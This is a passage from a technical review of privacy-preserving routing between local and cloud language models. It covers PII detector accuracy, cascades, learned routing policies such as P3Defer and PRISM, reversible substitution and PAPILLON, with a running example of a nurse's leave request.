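In another test, a user said early in a conversation that "marigold" would stand for an account number, and much later gave the number as the value of "marigold". Recall dropped as the distance between the two statements grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few such cases, but the model's design may also contribute. Privacy Filter accepts 128,000 tokens at once, yet if each of its eight layers attends to only 128 tokens in each direction, a clue can affect labels no more than 1,024 tokens away (8 × 128), or roughly 750 English words.

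### Why scores fall outside the benchmark

Detectors do best on text that resembles their training data. The best models that Garza and colleagues tested, including a conventional NER classifier, reached a recall of about 0.98 on AI4Privacy data similar to their training data. On an English dataset from another source, recall fell to 0.737 for the classifier, 0.700 for a tuned Llama model and 0.776 for GPT-4, which was given worked examples with each request. Some figures in the paper's text and tables disagree, so small differences between its models mean little, but these inconsistencies are too small to explain a drop of 20 points or more.

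*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the model of that name on 32 datasets without further training. Recall was 0.849 on AI4Privacy data, 0.841 on English customer-support messages, 0.818 on medical questions and 0.490 on English financial text. In the financial text, the filter found formatted account numbers but missed facts such as an employer's name. Uppala counted a span only if its boundaries matched exactly, which is stricter than counting tokens. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a recall of 0.627 and a precision of 0.619 on the 100 synthetic samples that come with Privacy Filter. False alarms on dates and missed non-English addresses accounted for many of the errors.

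Real messages are also messier than benchmark sentences. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled templates with invented details, some cleanly punctuated and others with typos, abbreviations, run-on sentences or a mixture of languages. On the messy text, recall for locations fell from 0.725 to 0.457 for both spaCy and Presidio, and from 0.938 to 0.471 for the small language model. Presidio's patterns still caught every US social security number. The language model's recall for card numbers fell from 1.000 to 0.543, mostly because it mislabelled them as social security numbers. A router that removes both types would still hide the mislabelled numbers, so the drop overstates how many card numbers would leak.

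People also allude to private facts or disguise them. On *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio caught 2% of partial mentions and 7% of deliberately obscured ones. It also caught 7% of the most sensitive items in any form, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But those two are cloud models, so a router can't use them to detect private data without sending that data to the cloud.

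Some of the variation comes from the labels used to score detectors. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel a newer AI4Privacy dataset using written definitions. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples marked positive in either set of labels were positive only in the original. For example, the original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. Scoring the same detector output against one set of labels instead of the other changed recall by up to 69 percentage points. Hsu and Berlin work for Cisco and were promoting their own detector, but this finding doesn't depend on how well that detector performs.

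Low scores can mislead for the same reason. Uppala measured a precision of 0.324 on the medical questions, but that dataset counts only details about the person asking as personal data. If a mother writes about her son, hiding his name counts as a false positive, even though most owners would want it hidden. *PIIBench* (2026) merged ten datasets and gave Presidio an F1 score of 0.14. (F1 combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.) The merged collection contains many types of personal data that Presidio doesn't look for.

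A good detector scores 0.98 on text like its training data. For Privacy Filter on unfamiliar text without tuning, 0.5 to 0.85 is a more realistic guess if the router needs to find each span exactly.

### From one identifier to a whole request

Even with a recall of 0.98 per identifier, a detector can miss at least one when a request contains many. If its misses are independent, it catches all n identifiers with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is about 94% for the three direct identifiers in Maria's request and about 67% for a letter with 20, so about one such letter in three leaks something. With a recall of 0.85, the figure for 20 identifiers is 4%. The court documents in *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) contained 86 private entities on average, and the chance of catching all 86 with a recall of 0.98 is about 18%.

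Misses are rarely independent, because the same odd format or unfamiliar language tends to cause repeated errors. For the same average recall, the chance of catching all 20 could range from 60%, if no document had more than one miss, to 98%, if all the misses fell in the same few documents. Clustered misses leave the average user better off but repeatedly expose the same people's data.

Once a detector has found "Keller" anywhere in a request, a simple text search can find the other occurrences, so the detector only has to catch a repeated name once.

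### Whose details the detectors miss

Pham and colleagues collected about 12,000 real but uncommon names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. "Adomite", for example, is a surname that resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short, ambiguous texts and tested twelve language models. GPT-4o found 98% of popular American first names but 69% of the uncommon names, and only 10% of those resembling minerals. GPT-5-mini found 86% of the uncommon names. Newer generations generally did better, but a local router may have to use a small model. The small models found between 71% and 87%, and the one that found the most, Llama 3.1 8B, also invented names.

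The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong. The test therefore exaggerates how often models make these mistakes in ordinary messages. It still shows that the risk depends on a person's name, since a model would rarely miss Williams but might miss Adomite every time. OpenAI likewise warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials.

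Average recall can hide poor detection for some users. A detector that catches 99.5% of names for 95% of users, but only 69% for the other 5%, still has an overall recall of 98%.

Evidence on how well Privacy Filter handles non-Latin scripts is mixed. Uppala measured F1 scores of 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Persian, against an average of 0.21 for seven languages in the Latin alphabet. OpenAI's synthetic tests found a recall of 0.890 for Russian and 0.856 for Arabic, which use the same scripts as Ukrainian and Persian. Uppala's texts were encyclopaedic and probably named mostly public figures, whom Privacy Filter is designed not to flag, so low scores were to be expected in every language. That doesn't explain why the scores for Ukrainian and Persian were so much lower than for English on the same kind of text. An owner whose users write in such languages should assume that the filter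 is weak until tests on their own messages suggest otherwise.

### The cost of false alarms

A router that removes anything doubtful can also remove information the cloud model needs. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter shows an email about a product launch on 18 September, with the launch date masked as a private date. That date identifies nobody, and a cloud model drafting a reply would no longer have it.

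A larger share of a detector's alarms are false in everyday use than on benchmarks, because benchmark sentences are full of identifiers and most real messages contain few. Suppose 1 message in 100 contains a passport number, and a detector catches 98% of those but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 98 correctly and 99 wrongly, so about half its alarms are false. If it raises false alarms on only 0.1% of the others, about nine in ten of its alarms are correct. Hsu and Berlin held each detector to a 0.1% limit, separately for each category, using 100,000 real chatbot conversations.

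Owners respond to false alarms very differently. Equalify, a project at the University of Illinois Chicago that processes course materials, uses Presidio with a minimum score of 0.85. It switched off the detectors for names, dates and places because they often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for personal data. With those settings, Presidio would miss Maria's name. deepset, whose Haystack software also builds on Presidio, uses a default minimum score of 0.35 and looks for every supported type of personal data. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but an owner who installs Presidio without checking the settings doesn't know which behaviour to expect.

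### Choosing an operating point

The removal threshold in the previous section applies to the probability that a phrase is private, but a detector's score is not necessarily a probability. A Presidio score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of findings with that score are correct, so the owner has to choose the threshold by counting errors at different settings.

The owner needs a sample of the requests that the router will actually handle, stored as carefully as any other private text. At least two people should mark the private details according to the owner's policy and settle their disagreements, since otherwise the test inherits the labelling problems that Hsu and Berlin found. The owner then runs the detector at several settings and counts the errors. The numbers here are invented:

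| Minimum score | Details missed | False alarms | Cost if a leak is 9 times as bad | Cost if a leak is 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 | 290 | 1,520 |
| Medium | 12 | 90 | 198 | 690 |
| Low | 8 | 260 | 332 | 660 |

The medium setting is best for an owner who considers a leak nine times as bad as a needless removal, and the low setting is best for one who considers it fifty times as bad. A school might use the low setting for pupils' names and the medium one for dates. It makes sense to choose a setting for each category, and to check recall by language and by type of name as well as overall.

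A detector can easily look better than it is when tested on a small sample. If it misses none of n phone numbers, the owner can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 3/n. Supporting a claim of 98% recall therefore takes about 150 phone numbers with no misses, and the same for every other category. The test examples should be different from the ones used to choose the detector's setting.

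If no setting is good enough, the labelled requests can serve as training data. Uppala found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller multilingual model, outperformed the untuned Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of synthetic English text, or 100 of customer support text in French, German or Spanish. On medical questions it needed about 1,000. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 score on a collection of medical and legal questions from 0.545 to 0.962 by training it on a tenth of the available examples. Part of that gain came from learning whose information the dataset counts as private, which the model would also have to learn for an owner's policy. OpenAI still recommends keeping human review in medical, legal and financial work.

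### Maria's request after detection

Maria's request is an easy case for Privacy Filter. It is in English, and a clue comes before each number. If her staff number counts as an account number, the clue-before results give a chance of 0.994 × 1.000 × 0.919, or about 91%, that the filter catches all three direct identifiers, again assuming independence. With placeholders in their place, the text reads:

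> I'm PERSON_1, 43, the school nurse in a town of 6,000 people. Please write a letter to my head teacher asking for eight weeks' leave for chemotherapy. My staff number is ID_1 and my phone number is PHONE_1.

The filter worked as defined. Its eight categories don't cover "school nurse", "chemotherapy" or the size of a town, and her age doesn't count as a date. But the policy doesn't allow any of these four details to reach the cloud model, so the router needs a second check to find them. A prompted local model could do this if its instructions name occupations, ages, places and health conditions. Its findings should add to the filter's and never cancel them, so that a mistake by the local model can't put Maria's name back into the text.

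## Choosing between the local model and the cloud model

In Maria's request, the filter found three direct identifiers, and the local model found her age, job, town and illness. The router must now use these findings to choose between the local and cloud models. The simplest rules depend only on the findings, while others also depend on how well the local model can do the task.

### Hard rules and scores

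A hard rule keeps a request local if the detector finds any identifier. It tolerates more misses than redaction does, because the detector needs to catch only one identifier instead of all of them. If the detector catches each of Maria's three identifiers with probability 0.85, and its misses are independent, redaction hides all three 61% of the time, while the hard rule keeps her letter on the device 99.7% of the time.

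The rule is crude, though. It keeps "How long should a leave letter be? Thanks, Maria" local because of one name that the router could have removed. It also sends a question about infections after a positive HIV test to the cloud if the writer gives no name or number.

To calculate a sensitivity score, the router gives each detail a weight based on its type and adds up the weights. It then compares the total with a threshold. Suppose names and illnesses count 0.9 each, staff and phone numbers 0.8, jobs and towns 0.3, and ages 0.2, with a threshold of 1. Maria's letter scores 4.2 and stays local, while the question signed "Maria" scores 0.9 and can go to the cloud. But the sum doesn't reflect how details combine. Maria's age, job and town may fit only one person, yet they total 0.8 and can go to the cloud. A holiday question that names four towns scores 1.2 and stays local.

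### Cascades

In a cascade, the local model answers first, and the router calls the cloud model only if that answer seems too weak. In *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two common ways to judge the answer. A confidence-based cascade prompts the local model to rate its confidence in the answer. A logit-based cascade uses the scores the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, since low scores suggest that the answer was a guess.

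Both methods save money because the local model handles the easy requests. Neither signal indicates whether a request is private, so if the local model handles Maria's letter poorly, the cascade sends the whole request to the cloud, including the mention of chemotherapy.

*SWARM-LLM* (2026) measures a cascade's exposure as the share of raw prompts, and of tokens, that leave the device. Total exposure can fall substantially while the most private requests are still sent to the cloud, so the paper also counts sensitive prompts separately. However, this count covers only ten prompts, which are "safety" prompts used as a proxy for sensitive ones.

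### A learned policy: P3Defer

Zhang and colleagues built P3Defer to weigh privacy and quality together. They knew of only one earlier cascade that considered privacy, whose local model rewrites the query before sending it. In P3Defer, the local model drafts an answer, and a small policy network then chooses whether to return the draft, send the query to the server as written, or mask the private words and send the rest.

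The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward is

R = quality + λ × privacy

where quality measures how close the final answer is to a reference answer, privacy measures whether the query leaks anything, and λ sets how much privacy counts. A policy trained with a small λ will accept more leaks for better answers. The owner therefore has to choose λ before training, and can't easily change it afterwards.

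Masking relies on a "private memory", a list of private words taken from a large collection of text. The system compares each word in the query with the list by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. If "chemotherapy" is on the list, the system can also catch the misspelling "chemotherpy".

The researchers used Gemma 2B as the local model and Gemma 7B as the server model, and tested them on school maths problems, patients' health questions and email threads. They compared P3Defer with several cascades, including a confidence-based one:

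| Task | Method | Queries sent to the server | Private words leaked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Confidence-based | 100% | 95% | 52.9 |
| Maths problems | P3Defer | 66% | 20% | 56.0 |
| Health questions | Confidence-based | 96% | 98% | 62.0 |
| Health questions | P3Defer | 70% | 24% | 63.9 |
| Emails | Confidence-based | 100% | 81% | 56.5 |
| Emails | P3Defer | 45% | 16% | 61.2 |

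P3Defer leaks far less and gives better answers, probably because the small model sometimes succeeds where the larger one fails. It still leaks about a fifth of the private words.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 88% to 95% of P3Defer's calls to the server were "safe", but for the maths problems, most of those calls were safe only if the masking worked. The confidence-based cascade sent every maths problem to the server, and 28% of its calls were safe, so only 28% of the problems contained nothing private. P3Defer sent 66% of the problems, so most of its safe calls must have been masked queries.

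The private memory is also fixed in advance, so it misses new private words and synonyms. If Maria wrote "my infusions", a list containing "chemotherapy" wouldn't catch it. The experiment also understates the trade-off in routing today, because both Gemma models are small enough to run on a laptop.

Later work suggests that a learned policy matters most when the local model is weak. *Privacy-R1* (2025) tested one on medical conversations with many added personal details. With a one-billion-parameter local model, answering everything locally gave a quality score of 25.5%. The learned policy beat PAPILLON, the delegation system by Li and colleagues, by 30.2 points. In a comparison using an eight-billion-parameter local model, the policy's advantage in quality was only 0.6 points, though it also leaked less.

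### PRISM, step by step

*PRISM* combines a score, a trained gate and added noise. It first builds a sensitivity profile of the prompt. A detector such as Presidio finds the named entities, and the system gives each one a weight between 0 and 1, with names weighing more than nationalities, and adds up the weights. If the prompt contains a first-person pronoun or a person's name, the system then marks every entity for protection. Otherwise it marks none. For example, it marks "Tokyo" in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?"

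In the second step, a soft gate converts the score and the marks into three probabilities, for the cloud, the device and a collaboration of the two. The developers trained it on prompts with labelled routes. The router always takes the most probable route, so the same prompt always goes the same way. The gate doesn't receive the text, so if the detector doesn't recognise "chemotherapy" as an entity, the word can't affect the route.

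The third step applies only to the collaborative route. The device adds noise to each marked entity under local differential privacy, which means that the noise goes in before the data leaves the device. The method is randomised response. If an entity has K possible values, the device sends the true one with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. *PRISM* does this twice, first for the entity's category and then for its value, and divides the total ε between the two. The main experiments used 0.3 for the category and 0.7 for the value. With 10 categories and 50 values in each (invented figures), the true category survives 13% of the time and the true value 4% of the time after that, so a real name gets through about once in 200 prompts. "Tokyo" may become "Emma" or "JPMorgan".

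The system can also vary the split according to how sensitive a category is:

ε₁ = ε × w / (w + (1 − w)α)

where ε₁ is the category's share, w is the weight and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The value gets the remainder. The paper describes this as hiding the category of a name more heavily than that of a place. The formula does the opposite, since a larger ε means less noise. A name with w = 1 keeps its category as often as the budget allows, and its value becomes completely random. This is arguably the better behaviour, because a random name in place of a real one leaves the sentence readable, but a developer who follows the description will build a different system from one who follows the formula.

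In the last step, the cloud model receives the noisy prompt and returns a sketch, an outline of at most 100 tokens. The local model then writes the full answer from the sketch and the original prompt. For the trip to "Emma", the sketch includes a museum or park and casual dining. The local model has to supply everything specific to Tokyo, such as Shinjuku and the izakaya, though it probably contains less information about the city than the larger cloud model.

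The test set had 160 prompts, 40 each on tourism, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The local models had between 1.1 and 3.8 billion parameters and ran on a gaming laptop, and the cloud models were GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. One baseline added noise to every token and another only to named entities, and the other two used a single model with the original prompt:

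| Method | Time (seconds) | Energy used by the device (joules) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 5.1 | 296 | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.9 | 687 | 6.88 |
| Noise on entities | 21.2 | 1,771 | 5.94 |
| Noise on every token | 20.6 | 1,708 | 5.72 |
| Device only | 17.8 | 1,574 | 5.09 |

*PRISM* leads partly because it sends harmless prompts to the cloud unaltered. If all 40 general-knowledge prompts were sent this way and scored as well as the cloud-only average, the other 120 averaged about 6.5, which is still higher than the noise baselines. But the scores are somewhat unstable. With TinyLlama as the local model, quality was 5.28 when GPT-4o wrote the sketch and 7.19 when Qwen3 did, a gap that doesn't appear with the other three local models.

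More seriously, the researchers measured speed, energy and quality, but not leakage. They didn't attack the noisy prompts or count how many sensitive prompts the gate sent to the cloud unaltered. The mathematical guarantee covers only the marked entities, and it weakens as their number grows. With ε = 1, changing one entity can multiply the probability of any given output by at most 2.7, but changing four can multiply it by up to 55. In one of the paper's examples, the altered prompt names the patient IBM but still describes her as a 28-year-old female with headache and dizziness. Maria's letter would also go out with her age, job and illness intact.

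### Privacy Guard: one system for cost and privacy

Cloud providers charge by the token, so a shorter prompt costs less and may also reveal less. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (Langiu, 2026) presents a system built on this idea. A local model summarises the prompt and splits it into smaller tasks. The router then sends each task, according to its remaining risk, to one of four tiers: free or untrusted services, standard commercial services, services in a suitable jurisdiction such as the EU, and hardware the institution controls.

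Using a local model can save a lot of money. In a test with 118 long system logs, the local model found the cause of a fault and translated it, and only writing an email about it was counted at cloud prices. The estimated bill fell from $6.71 to $0.16. On a more varied set of 1,000 prompts, a seven-billion-parameter local model cut costs by 45%.

The results don't support Langiu's claim that saving tokens and protecting secrets are mathematically the same operation. The same model let through 420 of the 3,250 secrets planted in those prompts, or 12.9%. Langiu assumes that a summary drops sensitive details because the task doesn't need them. That is false for the question about two cancer drugs, which is about the sensitive details themselves, and whenever the summariser keeps a password because it looks relevant.

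The failures also depended heavily on the setup. In an earlier run with the same model on different software, all 40 prompts leaked at least one secret. A larger model wasn't reliably better. On the hardest prompts, a 30-billion-parameter model leaked 54.4% of the secrets and a 70-billion-parameter one leaked 1.2%. Langiu therefore recommends running fixed pattern rules before the local model. None of these tests measured whether the system routes tasks to the right tier.

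### When a cost router decides about privacy

Many routers on the market choose a model only by cost and quality, sending hard requests to a strong model and easy ones to a weak model. If the weak model is local, an owner might assume this is safe enough.

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three open-source routers from the RouteLLM project and two commercial ones from Amazon. Their privacy test used 200 prompts from PUPA, a collection that Li and colleagues made from real WildChat conversations containing personally identifiable information. The prompts covered finance and company matters, healthcare, job and visa applications, and quoted emails or messages. For each prompt, a RouteLLM router chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B by predicting from past human preferences which model would give the better answer.

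*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) takes counts from a chart by Kassem and colleagues. The router sent 146 of the 200 prompts to GPT-4o, including 33 of the 50 on healthcare. If Mistral-7B had been the local model, two-thirds of the healthcare prompts would have left the device. Kassem and colleagues saw no cause for concern because they considered the split between the models balanced, but the counts look less balanced than that.

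The router also sent 75% of the prompts in the other three groups to GPT-4o, so it wasn't singling out medical prompts. Its choices depended on the type of task, and it wasn't designed to keep private text local. It sent every simple arithmetic problem to GPT-4o, even sums that the weak model could do equally well. When the researchers added maths or coding words to prompts that had gone to the weak model, 98% of the routes changed. If Maria asked for her letter and a formula to count her remaining leave days, the request for the formula might cause the details of her chemotherapy to be sent to the cloud.

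Other cost routers would make different mistakes. Chen cites a test in which another RouteLLM router, at its default threshold, sent every task to the weak model. If the weak model had been local, this would have protected everyone's privacy, but only by accident and only until someone adjusted the threshold.

A hosted router receives the request before choosing a model, so the text leaves the device even if the router chooses the local one. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) proposes choosing the model with secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without the input being revealed to any of them. Running the router on the device is simpler if the device is powerful enough.

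### How errors add up

Suppose a router handles 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are sensitive. It has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning that it keeps 10% of the harmless requests local by mistake:

| Request | Kept local | Sent to the cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

The router sends 50 sensitive requests to the cloud and keeps 900 harmless ones local, so almost half of the requests on the local route could have gone to the cloud. That share grows when sensitive requests are rarer, as it does with a detector's false alarms.

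A recall of 95% is also optimistic. P3Defer recognised 86% to 89% of the queries with private content, and at that rate a router would miss 110 to 140 of the 1,000 sensitive requests.

### How far local models trail

The harm from those 900 needless local answers depends on how much worse the local model is than the cloud model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines several difficult benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on this index and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop.

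Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which he runs on his laptop, scored 52 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's score had risen two points since June, probably because the index or the test settings had changed, so the eight-point gap between Qwen and Claude Fable 5 is approximate. OpenAI and Google have released newer cloud models since then.

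Models small enough to run on phones are much further behind. In September, the best open model with fewer than four billion parameters was MiniCPM5-2B, which scored 15 in Artificial Analysis's tests. The next best scored 11. The type of device therefore matters more than whether the owner uses the latest cloud model.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. For open models of any size, Epoch AI put the average lag in 2026 at four months, but most users can't run the largest of these at home.

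Large local models can also be slow. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a conventional 70-billion-parameter model writes 8 to 12 tokens a second on a high-end Mac laptop. At that speed, a model like the one that leaked only 1.2% of the secrets in the Privacy Guard test would need about half a minute to write a 300-token prompt. A 27-billion-parameter model of the same design should be two or three times as fast, but one that reasons for 3,000 tokens before answering could still take a couple of minutes.

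The gap doesn't matter much for Maria's letter, because the index tests hard science questions and programming, and a laptop model can write a polite request for leave. It matters far more for someone debugging a large program on a phone.

A router can account for this with a threshold like the one for removing a doubtful phrase, except that a weaker answer does the same harm, G, whether or not the request is sensitive. With L again as the harm from a leak, the local model is the better choice when the probability that the request is sensitive exceeds G/L. If a leak is 20 times as bad as a weaker answer, the router should use the local model for any request with more than a 5% chance of being sensitive.

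The owner can use the same comparison to choose a setting. Suppose a more lenient setting lowers the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% but also lowers recall from 95% to 85%. In the example of 10,000 requests, the lenient setting leaks 150 requests instead of 50 and keeps 1,030 local instead of 1,850. The stricter setting therefore prevents 100 leaks but answers 820 more requests locally, so it is worth using only if a leak is more than 8.2 times as bad as a weaker answer. As local models improve, G shrinks and strict settings become easier to justify.

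### Long prompts, hidden topics and fallbacks

Long prompts cause errors because a private detail can be buried in them. In the Privacy Guard test, all 420 leaked secrets came from long pasted logs, where the local model missed a third of the planted secrets. It missed none in the other prompts. Checking a long text in short pieces should help, but scattered details can then go unnoticed. If Maria pasted a ten-page file with her age on page 1, her job on page 4 and her town on page 9, each piece might pass on its own. The router should check the pieces separately, merge the findings and score the whole list. The same problem arises when details accumulate over several turns of a conversation.

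Detectors are also poor at recognizing sensitive topics that are only alluded to, as when someone writes "the day unit on Tuesdays" instead of "chemotherapy". *PRISM* would mark nothing for protection in a terse request such as "School nurse, 43, needs eight weeks off for chemotherapy, draft letter", because it contains neither a name nor a first-person pronoun. A safer design lets cues such as pronouns raise a request's protection but never lower it. A local model that judges the whole meaning could catch more of these cases, but it would add another model call to each request.

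The most avoidable error is falling back to the cloud when the local model fails. A cascade can leak a private prompt even when everything runs normally, because it sends the original prompt to the cloud if the local model's answer is poor. This happens more often with weaker local models, so phone users are the most exposed. A prompt that is too long for the local model can also leak if the software automatically switches to a cloud model that accepts longer ones.

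The router should first use the policy to decide which routes a request may take, and only then compare the quality of the answers those routes would give. Maria's policy allows the local route or a rewritten prompt. If the local model's letter is clumsy, the router can try again, use a larger local model or send the cloud model a rewritten prompt, but it can't send her original prompt.

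## Rewriting a request before the cloud model sees it

Maria's policy lets the cloud model help with her letter only if the router rewrites her request first. The router can swap individual details and keep the rest of the text, or it can write a new prompt that makes the same request but reveals less. Swapping is faster and easier to check, but it hides only the details on the router's list.

### Reversible substitution

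In reversible substitution, the device puts a stand-in in place of each detail the detector marked, records the pairs in a table, and uses the table to restore the originals in the reply. The 2024 survey *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* describes an early system of this kind, PP-TS.

The stand-in for a private detail can be a placeholder, such as PERSON_1, or a surrogate, which is a realistic false value, such as "Ashley Wise" for "Maria Keller". Placeholders need numbers because Presidio's standard output gives every person the same tag, which makes it impossible to restore the right names in a reply about two people. *P2Skill* (2026) tests Presidio only after adding numbers, a table on the device for restoring the original values, and an instruction telling the cloud model to copy each placeholder exactly.

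Agyemang and colleagues keep the table in memory for a single request. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that saves an encrypted table for each conversation, so that a user can resume the conversation later. The encryption stops someone who copies only the conversation files from reading the table. It doesn't stop a program running under Maria's account, because the key is stored on the same device.

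### How restoration fails

The device can restore an original value only if the cloud model repeats its substitute. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) tracked substitutes through three cloud models and found that recovery depended mainly on how often each model repeated them. An omission is harmless if the reply had no reason to mention Maria's phone number, but it matters if her letter comes back without a signature.

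Cloud models also change the stand-ins, so PERSON_1 may come back as "Person 1", and "Ashley Wise" as "Ms Wise". SurrogateShield searches the reply first for exact matches, starting with the longest, then for single words from any stand-in it hasn't yet found, and finally for approximate matches. It limits the second search to missing stand-ins because replacing every "Ashley" with the original name could turn "Ashley County" into "Maria County".

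*PromptGraph* is stricter. It restores a placeholder only if the identifier is in the table and passes a check against details stored with it, and it leaves altered or invented placeholders as they are. Maria would notice a stray PERSON_7 in her letter but might miss a colleague's name that a loose match had put in the wrong sentence, so the strict rule seems better whenever a text mentions several people.

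Grammar causes subtler errors. Russian surnames change with case, number and gender, so the device has to restore the right form as well as the right name. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), most of 199 faulty restorations had a wrong surname form, such as the plural "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". Under earlier versions of the paper's scoring program, which accepted such plurals, Russian restoration would have looked 99.8% to 99.9% accurate. Names the detector missed never get a placeholder, so they count as leaks and are not included in the restoration rate.

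English has a milder form of the problem. If the surrogate for "Maria Keller" is "Thomas Reed", the cloud model may write "he", and swapping the original name back in doesn't correct the pronoun.

### When the task needs the real value

Restoring hidden values perfectly doesn't help if the answer depends on them. Suppose someone asks which pharmacies are open near their home. The cloud model can't answer if the address is replaced with a placeholder, and it answers for the wrong street if the address is replaced with a surrogate. SurrogateShield handles such questions by shifting the house number by two to eight, which keeps the answer useful but reveals the street to the provider. If the message mentions a topic such as HIV, abortion or domestic violence, the program replaces the whole address, which makes the answer worse.

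Surrogates can do more damage than placeholders. If the router swaps one drug for another in a question about side effects, the reply will read well but describe the wrong drug. A placeholder at least marks where information is missing.

Li and colleagues measured how much plain redaction lowers answer quality. On real requests, GPT-4o-mini gave answers at least as good as the original ChatGPT answers 88.2% of the time when it saw the full text, and 77.2% of the time when the private details were removed.

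### Surrogates against placeholders

Jathanna used BERTScore to compare SurrogateShield's surrogates with Presidio's placeholders on 1,124 synthetic queries. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Queries with surrogates scored 94.85%, and queries with placeholders scored 81.59%.

The gap is real but is weak evidence of better answers, because the test only compared each altered query with the original. A sentence with a false name naturally resembles the original more than one with a tag. Each method also used its own detector. Presidio's date detector flags every kind of date, and only about half of what it flagged as birth dates were birth dates, so part of its lower score comes from needless removals. Jathanna leaves a test of answer quality to future work.

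Jathanna also had Claude Haiku try to recover 196 original values. It recovered none from the surrogates and three from the placeholders, which is too small a difference to show that surrogates are safer. The paper reports that no original value reached the cloud, although by one of its counts the detector missed 3.4% of them. Both figures can be true if the program replaced only part of each missed value and sent the rest to the cloud, since the leak test looked only for whole values.

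*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that format matters. In its test, GPT-4 answered 31 factual questions about invented customer orders. After restoration, all 31 answers were right when the false values kept the original format, compared with 24 when they had the wrong format, such as a four-digit ZIP code, and 22 when they were random strings. The test didn't include numbered placeholders, which are much easier to copy than random strings.

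Realistic surrogates are also hard to produce. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026), two people inspected 197 surrogates that a commercial tool had put into health records. They judged 65% well formed and 23% defective, and disagreed about most of the rest. Some defective surrogates were partly masked with the letter x, and others clashed with the surrounding text.

### PAPILLON

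PAPILLON, the system that Li and colleagues built for privacy-conscious delegation, works in three steps:

1. The Prompt Creator, which is the local model with one set of instructions, turns the user's request q into a less revealing prompt q′.
2. The cloud model answers q′ without seeing q.
3. The Information Aggregator, which is the same local model with different instructions, combines the reply with q and writes the final answer.

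In one example, a user wants an email applying for an operations job at WIPRO in Noida. The rewritten request is for a formal email to "a company" about the same kind of job.

They measure leakage as the share of private items that survive in the new prompt:

Leak(q′) = (1/n) Σ J(q′, p_j)

Here p_1 to p_n are the private items in the request, and J is 1 if a judging model finds item p_j in q′ and 0 otherwise. A judging model also compares the final answer with the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time. If its verdict depends on the order, the comparison counts as a tie, and a tie counts as preserved quality.

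PUPA, their collection of WildChat requests, has 901 entries with about three private items each. They kept 237 for testing and drew on the other 664 for tuning. An optimiser tried out different wordings for both sets of instructions and rewarded good answers, low leakage and well-formed prompts. With GPT-4o-mini as the cloud model, the tuned system scored as follows:

| Local model | Quality preserved | Private items leaked |
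|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9% | 24.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small (22B) | 85.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 7.5% |

The best version preserved quality on 85.5% of requests and leaked 7.5% of the private items. The leak rate is per item, so with three items in each request, between 8% and 23% of requests would have leaked at least one.

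The paper gives less attention to its most telling comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B answered every request by itself. With no cloud model and no leakage, it reached 81.5%. PAPILLON leaked some private information and scored four percentage points higher, a difference of about nine of the 237 test requests, and human raters agreed with the quality judge only 65% to 71% of the time. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) suggests that the local model could be more selective about when it calls the cloud, and these results support that.

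Some failures came from the rewriting itself. When a user wanted an email rewritten, PAPILLON produced a prompt about cost-effective transport. Mistral Small hid personal names but often left in nationalities and company names, and it was less reliable with text the user had pasted in for translation.

### Retesting with essential and non-essential details

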